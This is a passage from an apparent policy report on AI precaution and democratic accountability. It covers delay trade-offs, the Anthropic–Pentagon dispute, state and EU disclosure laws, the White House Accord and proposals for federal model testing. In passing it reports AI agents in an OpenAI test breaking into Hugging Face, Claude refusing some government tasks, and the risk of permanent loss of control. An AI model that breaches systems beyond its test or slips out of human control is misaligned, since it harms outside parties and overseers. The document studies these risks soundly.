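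Under the same assumptions, and with eight billion people alive, the six-week delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.009 percentage points. The ten-year halt would have to lower it by about 0.8 points. This comparison leaves out future generations and the length of the lives saved, which the formal models of delay include.

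The figures probably overstate the harm of a short delay, because medical researchers could keep using existing models and a new drug would still need years of clinical trials. A delay of a few weeks for useful safety work is therefore fairly easy to defend. Supporters of a ten-year halt have to show that it would make AI considerably safer, and they cannot do that just by pointing out how bad extinction would be.

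### Innocent until proven guilty

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, objects to placing the burden of proof on developers. The R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* quotes his proposal to treat new algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and to rely on "actual evidence of harm". The article adds that product liability and other laws already cover most uses of AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) also favors rules for particular applications over general rules for language models.

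The comparison with a criminal trial is weaker than it seems. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong, but a regulator that refuses to license a model is not punishing anyone. Drug companies already have to show that a product is acceptably safe before they sell it. The presumption of innocence should still protect people who could go to prison, as executives could under the Sanders–Casar bill.

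Thierer's approach works well for damage that people can repair. An injured customer can sue, and the company can fix the product. But no court could repair a permanent loss of control over AI, so evidence of actual harm would come too late to help.

Thierer and ITIF also object only to strong versions of the principle. ITIF defines the principle as a rule that developers must prove their technology will do no harm, which incident-reporting requirements do not ask of them. It prefers what it calls the innovation principle, which still allows guardrails where necessary.

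### Whether the rules protect large companies

Large companies might welcome strict rules because they can more easily afford to comply. If a safety case and an outside review cost $5 million, a company with a research budget of $5 billion would barely notice, but a start-up with $10 million would lose half its money. AEI warns that the precautionary principle can be used to justify protectionism. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Price criticizes, claimed that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

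A rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. Legislators can also exempt small developers by setting a threshold for computation or company size, which answers much of the objection to testing and reporting. The exemption would have to end if a small developer's model became as dangerous as a large developer's.

Even with exemptions, a halt could shield the companies that owned the best models when it began from competition. If existing models stayed in use, as under the draft treaty, those companies could keep selling them while the law stopped everyone else from training better ones. Lawmakers could tax the extra profits, but they would have to plan for this from the start.

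### A lead for China

American opponents of a slowdown often cite competition with China. Two months before the 2026 midterm elections, TechRadar's *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* quoted President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China."

The worry is reasonable because an authoritarian government with the strongest AI could threaten other countries, and its developers might take less care. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company could catch up within about six months of an American pause. If so, a long halt by the United States alone would be hard to defend. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a European ban would do little to reduce the danger while American and Chinese companies carried on.

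But the argument holds only if the winner can control what it builds. If neither country can, an American lead would affect only where the disaster started. The United States could also use part of its lead for safety. Even if two months of testing stopped all other progress, it would use only a third of a six-month lead. Many precautions would cause far less delay. For example, a company can report incidents while it continues to train models. Better security might even preserve the lead by making models harder to steal.

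The objection is much weaker against an agreement that both countries can verify. China's representative at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". The representative did not promise to slow down, but China would also suffer from a permanent loss of control. TechRadar reports that Amodei wants democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and eventually to coordinate with China on the most dangerous capabilities.

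### Whether safety makes the eventual failure larger

Even cheap and sensible precautions could do harm if they allowed AI to become more powerful before it failed. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would only make her injuries worse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

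1. A serious safety failure will happen, such as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures allow AI to become more powerful before it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not try to make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this implausible conclusion as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects it to say which premise is false.

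An optimist would reject the first premise, because good enough safety measures might prevent a failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that fallible people have to design and run those measures, and that reliability gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection. Even if the measures were usually adequate to the danger, one brief lapse could allow a failure. An optimist might instead propose limiting the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this can be worthwhile in ordinary cases but doubt that it would work against much more powerful systems.

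Suppose that without safeguards a failure is certain in three years, and that with them it would happen in six years, if at all. If the potential damage doubles every year, the later failure would be eight times as bad. The safeguards would reduce the expected damage only if they brought the chance of failure below one in eight. But Cappelen and colleagues concede that if the potential damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it.

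The first premise remains the weakest, because nobody knows that a failure is certain and people could decide to stop climbing. The argument is a fair warning about a safeguard that leads a company to build something more dangerous than it otherwise would have, but it does not count against a rule that prevents the company from building it. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. Unlike the other objections, theirs therefore counts more against mild precautions than against strong ones.

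### Accidents and dangers that build up slowly

If small failures are better than large ones, an early accident might help. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that people could use the alarm after an AI accident to win a ban on more powerful systems. Some points in the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's response to that paper also apply to the argument about the climber.

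Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims merely as a means to protect others. A regulator who did not intend an accident would have to rely on luck, because the accident would need to be bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to threaten humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they want to make use of accidents that happen anyway, and do not support causing them.

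Some dangers may also arise without smaller failures to warn of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but they could cover their shortfalls by borrowing from one another. The system looked sound until it reached a tipping point. If hospitals, markets and armies come to depend on AI in a similar way, the first visible failure could be a large one, and withholding safety measures would not make it smaller. Vredenburgh suggests testing the resilience of whole systems, as central banks now do with stress tests.

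Risks that build up slowly are a problem for the precautionary principle as well. Suppose a rule forbids any step with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new model carries a separate 0.05 percent chance. The rule would allow every model, but after 100 models the total risk would be almost 5 percent. Vredenburgh points out that the principle does not specify whether to judge each model on its own or the whole series, and thinks politicians' record on climate change suggests they will judge each model on its own.

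Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne share this pessimism about politics but argue that the principle, properly applied, would require a ban at some point. Each year of development makes further development more likely, because society comes to depend on AI, and a careful decision-maker would take that into account. The accumulated risk would also eventually pass whatever limit the principle set, even if nobody could say exactly when.

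A legislature could settle the question of scope by capping the total risk from all frontier models over a decade and counting each new model's risk against the cap. The regulator would then have to estimate how much risk each model added. Even METR's reviewers, who had far more access than most outsiders, could say only that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low.

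## What it means for AI developers to answer to elected bodies

Capping the total risk from frontier AI would require a numerical limit, which safety tests cannot determine because it depends on how much danger people are willing to accept. Each company now mostly makes that choice itself, although the danger extends to people who never bought its products. Some political philosophers see this as a form of public power that needs the public's authorization. Others doubt that more public involvement would help, and an elected government may want less caution than the companies do.

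### Private decisions with public effects

AI developers, like bakeries, make decisions without consulting voters, but a developer's mistakes are more likely to hurt people who aren't its customers. When OpenAI's staff let testing continue in July 2026, Hugging Face suffered the consequences without having agreed to the test. Developers also set rules for their customers, who can have fewer alternatives than a bakery's. If the few leading companies all forbid the same use of their models, a customer cannot avoid the rule by switching to a competitor.

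P2P Foundation's *AI as a Subject of Democratic Governance* reproduces the philosopher Shannon Vallor's November 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee. Vallor argues that nobody may justifiably subject free people to a power that shapes their basic liberties and opportunities if they have no say in it and it does not answer to them. The argument covers only AI with such effects, so a program that sorts holiday photographs needs no public mandate. Vallor also criticizes AI executives who ask for freedom from regulation so that they can protect humanity from extinction. John Locke made a similar complaint about absolute monarchs in 1689, mocking people who guard against foxes but feel safe being eaten by lions.

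*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons) adds that technology can settle political questions without a vote. An automated welfare system that makes its decisions hard to appeal can cut benefits as effectively as a new law. Kentucky officials withdrew an error-prone fraud-detection system, but social work remained automated and social workers did not regain their lost skills. Holding the designers accountable for their errors afterward would not have reversed that change.

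The political theorists Erman and Furendal explain in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that voters can authorize decision-makers directly, as EU citizens do when they elect the European Parliament, and that elected bodies can also delegate authority, even to a private organization. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law.

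AI companies have no such mandate. They have expertise and economic power, but neither entitles them to decide on other people's behalf, even if they sincerely try to pass on the public's concerns. Erman and Furendal call a body with a mandate a "democratic agent". A company can at most be an "agent of democracy", which supports values such as openness and accountability. Anthropic fit this description when it published its risk reports, which helped outsiders judge its models but did not give it the right to decide how much risk those outsiders should bear.

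Erman and Furendal also object to judging AI governance only by its results, because this ignores who chose the goals. On their view, a company that happened to take exactly the precautions voters wanted would still lack democratic authority. Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe might reasonably reply that the results matter more.

### Four arrangements that people call democratic

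Companies often say they are "democratizing" AI when they mean making it more widely available. Access to a chatbot gives people no say in how its maker develops the next one. Four arrangements do give the public some influence, but they differ in who makes the final decision.

| Arrangement | Example | Who has the final word |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting users | Anthropic had 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for Claude | The company |
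| Giving the public seats | A community representative on each laboratory safety committee in Cambridge | The whole committee, which can outvote its public members |
| Regulation by an elected legislature | The Cambridge ordinance on recombinant DNA | The legislature, within limits that courts enforce |
| State control | A government order that a company supply its models on the government's terms | The government |

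Cohen and Suzor (2024) explain in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that consultation is a weak check because the company chooses the participants and the questions, and can reject any recommendation as impractical. Interviews with people who work in AI suggest that commercial developers mostly ask for quick opinions on narrow matters, after they have already decided what to build. In a simple vote, users can also overlook a serious harm, such as harassment, that falls mainly on a minority.

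Cohen and Suzor want outsiders to be able to challenge a company's decisions. This requires ways for people to organize, information that does not come from the company, and a separation of powers. A legislature can provide all three through regulation, and voters can replace the legislators. State control makes the company obey, but the government that directs the company may also judge whether its AI is safe, which would remove the separation of powers.

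### Doubts about democratic control

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes involving more people more directly in decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that legitimacy does not require this wider participation, that it duplicates existing institutions, and that it uses so many resources that it creates new injustices. Himmelreich also argues that participants may overlook moral problems and that wider participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices its supporters care about. Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the public bodies that already make and carry out decisions.

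These are good objections to holding a citizens' meeting about every AI product, but they are much weaker against regulation by a legislature, which already exists. Himmelreich's alternative also works only if public agencies have authority over developers, and in 2026 American agencies had little authority over frontier models.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that legislators do not need to be experts in AI to regulate it, because they can hear expert testimony and do not have to direct every technical decision. But they need experts who disagree with one another, or the experts may end up controlling them. A legislature could hire its own specialists and give them access to the models, so that it does not have to rely on the developers' staff. A company may know better than legislators how likely an accident is, but that does not entitle it to decide that other people should accept the danger.

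Some critics fear governments more than companies. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that if both main parties in a country allow illegal surveillance of a minority, elections can be technically free and still leave that minority without a real choice. Governments should therefore disclose the AI they use, obey properly enacted laws and accept supervision by an authority independent of the executive.

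Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) gives reasons to distrust both governments and companies. It criticizes Gabon for suspending Facebook and TikTok in the name of fighting false information and cyberbullying. It also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic largely removed a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. Anthropic's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

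The article, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, recommends independent boards supported by watchdog groups, academic laboratories and councils of users. Meta's board has 21 members and can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts, as it did when Meta removed a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. But its wider recommendations do not bind the company, and Meta chose many of the first members and remains the board's only source of money. The article argues that an AI board should have binding powers, choose its own members and draw on a fund that the whole industry pays for.

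Such a board could resist pressure from companies and politicians, but nobody would have elected it. If its authority came only from a voluntary agreement, a company might be able to withdraw after an unwelcome decision. A legislature could solve both problems by giving the board a legal mandate and protecting its members from dismissal. The board would then be independent in its daily work but would still get its authority from elected representatives.

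### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls show that many Americans are worried about AI, but don't reliably show which policy they want. Campaigners for a superintelligence ban often cite a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted in the autumn of 2025. The poll's wording creates more doubt than its sampling, because a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

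The 64 percent who favored a ban include people who would wait until developers had proved superhuman AI safe and controllable, and people who never want it. These two groups would disagree about whether to allow it once developers had that proof. Another 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. Waiting for proof also sounds more attractive when the question leaves out possible drawbacks, such as delayed medical advances or a Chinese lead in AI.

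The institute's poll came before the incidents of summer 2026. After that November's elections, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that 67 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Four in five wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slowed development, as did almost 80 percent of Republicans. Wiblin does not give the exact questions, samples or dates.

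The result on safety rules closely resembles one that Gallup published in 2025, so it may not reflect opinion after the incidents. That spring, Gallup had about 3,100 adults choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Because Gallup's question mentioned slower development, it is better evidence that people would accept some delay. But most respondents in the same survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Fewer might have chosen the rules if the question had made them choose between rules and an American lead.

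Across these questions, only 2 to 9 percent of people chose the answer most favorable to speed, and 64 to 80 percent chose the cautious one. The cautious answers range from a complaint about pace to a permanent ban, so a politician cannot treat them as a mandate for any particular bill. They also don't measure how much people care. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the vote against Republicans in 2026.

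### A president who wants less precaution

American voters also elected President Trump, who opposes limits on AI. On September 22, 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage" superintelligence and not "rein it in". In the longer quotation in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he qualified this by saying that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely and law enforcement would rein things in if necessary.

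In his speech, Trump used "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI. According to Common Dreams, he seemed unaware that the word already had a narrower meaning. He therefore rejected limits on AI in general, but did not necessarily endorse systems that greatly outperform people.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke less than an hour before Trump. According to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), a new UN scientific report warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm, and Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech* reports that Guterres also warned of power passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals". Trump dismissed the warnings about AI by comparing them to failed predictions about climate change.

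A week later, Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced a voluntary accord. He said the companies understood they had to "self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord includes internal risk reviews, outside audits and oversight by company boards, but nobody can enforce it in court. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) quotes Elon Musk calling it "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies assessing only their own work.

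Trump has a democratic claim to make this choice. He holds an elected office and defended the policy openly, for reasons including economic growth and competition with China. If scientists or judges imposed stricter limits without a legal basis, they would be overruling a decision that voters can punish. But Congress is also elected and writes the laws, and voters gave both chambers to the Democrats five weeks after the accord.

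A government can choose less precaution without choosing less accountability. It could let companies develop AI as fast as they liked and still require them to report accidents, answer questions under oath and pay for the damage they cause. Voters could then see how the policy was working and change it. This is harder when companies police themselves, because they keep most of the control over the evidence.

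Trump's policy did not force any company to hurry. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the accord, and Dario Amodei said after the meeting that AI had "very real risks". A company does not defy an elected government by being more cautious than the law requires. The conflict is much more serious when the government insists on a use that the developer considers unsafe.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

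One example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

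Anthropic's reasons were partly precautionary. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier for security reasons. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military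 contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if unrelated to defense.

Hegseth presented this as a defense of democracy, writing that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but argues that it should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier that can withhold its technology may endanger an operation even if it intends no sabotage.

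This argument is strong against a company that tries to direct a war, but weaker against one that announces in advance what it will not sell, since the military can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. The two sides disagree about which description fits Anthropic. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had offered exceptions that the military would have to request by telephone in real time, which would resemble a veto. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

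Anthropic went to two courts because the government had used two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. Lin held that the government was free to choose another supplier but had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. She also held that the government had denied the company a fair process and misused a law about sabotage by adversaries.

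Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had considered invoking the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, two of three judges upheld a separate designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why.

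Because Anthropic trains some restrictions into its models, the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might not work as expected. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

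The judges also emphasized different facts. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down Claude once the military has deployed it. The government had dropped its claim to the contrary, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Washington court relied on Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

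Both rulings remain in effect. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains that Anthropic has a permanent injunction in California, but defense contractors must still follow the restrictions under the 2018 law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

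An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. That does not entitle it to punish a supplier for warning the public about a product's limits, especially when legislators depend on developers for much of what they know about AI. The government's case would be stronger if every leading developer refused the same use, because their refusals would work like a ban that no legislature had passed. Neither court decided whether the military should use AI for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. Congress could settle that by passing a law on each use. The phrase "all lawful uses" would then reflect a choice that elected representatives had made.

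## Disclosure, testing and the power to stop a model

Public authorities can require an AI developer to publish information, have outsiders test its models, or stop a model. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law providing for any of these measures for frontier AI. American developers were subject to a few state laws and had made promises to the president. The European Union had gone further, with a law that lets officials order a model off the European market.

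### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a report on every new covered model it releases. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months.

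New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives companies less time to report incidents. Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315, which also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | Training computation | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
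| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But no state official can order the company to adopt a stricter framework, so a company that promises little runs little risk of being fined for breaking its framework. The fines are also small for a large developer. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals less than half an hour of revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

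The public sees only part of what the state receives. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymized annual summary, beginning in 2027. The break-in at Hugging Face may have done too little damage for SB 53 to require a report.

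AEI still considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a better reason to begin with disclosure than to stop there, since a legislature that learns of a danger needs a way to act on it. California has begun to add one. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, the Associated Press reported.

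### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories have two days to report a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death.

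The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model or have the developer withdraw or recall it. No American agency has a comparable power written specifically for AI.

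The EU's law does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a dangerous model could reach customers before the Commission examined it. The Commission also cannot stop a company from training a model in California and using it there. A developer that disliked the rules could keep its strongest models out of Europe, which would protect Europeans from some misuse but not from a permanent loss of control over AI.

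### Voluntary reviews and the White House Accord

The federal government's review of unreleased models under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is secret and requires the developer's consent. In August, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Democratic senators demanded answers about the standards for judging a model's risk to national security. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Warner's office called those standards opaque and the oversight unpredictable. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked President Trump to release the framework for carrying out the order.

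Some secrecy is sensible because a published test for biological weapons knowledge could teach people what to look for. But if the criteria are secret too, Congress cannot tell whether officials reviewed a model carefully, approved it as a favor, or never saw it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, relies on the companies' own checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers:

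- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

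On December 3, the administration and the companies set dates for some of this. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put internal controls in place by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

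The Accord covers training as well as release, which many legal proposals do not. But it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who use six different methods, and nobody could compare the results. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but a company that misses a deadline will face embarrassment and no fine, and the next president could ignore it.

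The Accord mentions that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the audits go well, Congress will have a tested approach to copy.

### Registration

A government cannot supervise a model it does not know exists. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed a national registry of large AI models. Developers would confidentially give the government basic facts such as a model's size, training methods and known abilities. They would not need to prove the model was safe, but nobody could lawfully offer or use an unregistered one.

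Registration is a modest burden and would make stricter rules easier to introduce later. Regulators who found a flaw in one kind of model could see at once who else had built one. If Congress then added a safety test, it could cancel the registration of any model that failed, and other businesses would have to stop using it. The main weakness is that registration alone does not reduce the danger a model poses.

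Warner's bill of July 2026, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would require developers to register each frontier model and give the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, a copy at least 21 days before putting it on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available. Over a year, that minimum comes to $36.5 million, which is much more than a single fine in California but affordable for the largest developers.

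The NSA has experts and secure computers that few civilian agencies can match. But a spy agency holding a copy of every frontier model would be a tempting target for thieves, and it might want to use the models as well as test them. Congress oversees the NSA mostly behind closed doors, so voters would learn little about how the tests went.

### Mandatory tests without a veto

OpenAI proposed compulsory federal testing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint it published on June 2, 2026. The law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff and equipment. CAISI is a small body in the Commerce Department that already tests some models by agreement with their developers. Certified private organizations would also assess developers periodically, including their internal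 deployments and any progress toward recursive self-improvement.

CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, published a detailed critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) argues in it that on these terms "mandatory" comes close to "advisory". Publishing the findings would put reputational pressure on a company, and courts could make it pay for severe harm afterward. Khan considers that combination workable for most risks, but it is the weakest part of the design for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit cannot undo one.

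Khan's objection to the deadline is even stronger. Suppose CAISI has the staff to evaluate eight models a year, and five developers each submit four. Twelve of the 20 models would then reach the public without a finished evaluation. The rule would be weakest when companies were releasing models rapidly, which is when the public would need it most. Khan notes that this reverses the logic of precaution, because models would be permitted automatically when the regulator was overworked.

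Khan suggests either matching CAISI's budget to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. An extension would help with an occasional difficult case, but in the example it would only postpone the problem, because the backlog would grow by 12 models a year. CAISI would need more than twice its capacity, or a rule that let it skip models very similar to ones it had already tested. An early House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects hiring experts to be the hardest part, because AI companies can pay them much more.

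OpenAI has a reasonable argument for denying CAISI a veto. The blueprint warns against relying on a single gatekeeper, and Khan accepts that there is value in not letting one government censor decide which software people may use. The blueprint would also stop federal agencies from using models that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, so a developer that avoided testing would lose some customers. But this rule would not affect a company's best model if the company kept it for its own research.

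Several of the blueprint's terms still need definitions. Companies would report "critical safety incidents" involving deployed models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and one of the models was never meant for release. OpenAI's worst incident might therefore fall outside the rule it proposed. Agreeing on such a definition can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and Khan found that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

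Khan also questions who would do the testing. Private auditors make sense when there are thousands of companies to inspect, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Government staff could examine all of them without depending on them for fees. Even then, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers, who have most of the expertise. The companies could then largely decide how to measure recursive self-improvement, and therefore when it counts as dangerous.

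In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline that seems stricter. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that independent auditors would verify that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a covered model. If the law enforced this, a failed audit would block the release. However, the safeguards would come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards are usually voluntary. The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the outline partly for that reason in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. Cantwell's legislation would have to specify whether the safeguards are binding or voluntary.

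### The order of June 12

The US government has already stopped a frontier model once, using export law. On June 12, 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Officials had discovered that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). To ensure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

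The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and customers got the models back the next day. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the order had rested on national security concerns and was a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*), which means the government acted before it had those standards.

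The order shows that an agency can stop a commercial model almost immediately. But it relied on a law about foreign access that was not designed for this purpose, so officials had no obvious way to require a better safeguard without affecting American customers. Anthropic also had no published test from which to learn what it had to fix. Four months earlier, the same administration had tried to exclude Anthropic from government work after a public quarrel. Nobody has shown that the June order was retaliation, but without published criteria a company would find it hard to tell whether such an order was a safety decision or a punishment.

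### Proposals for a power to stop

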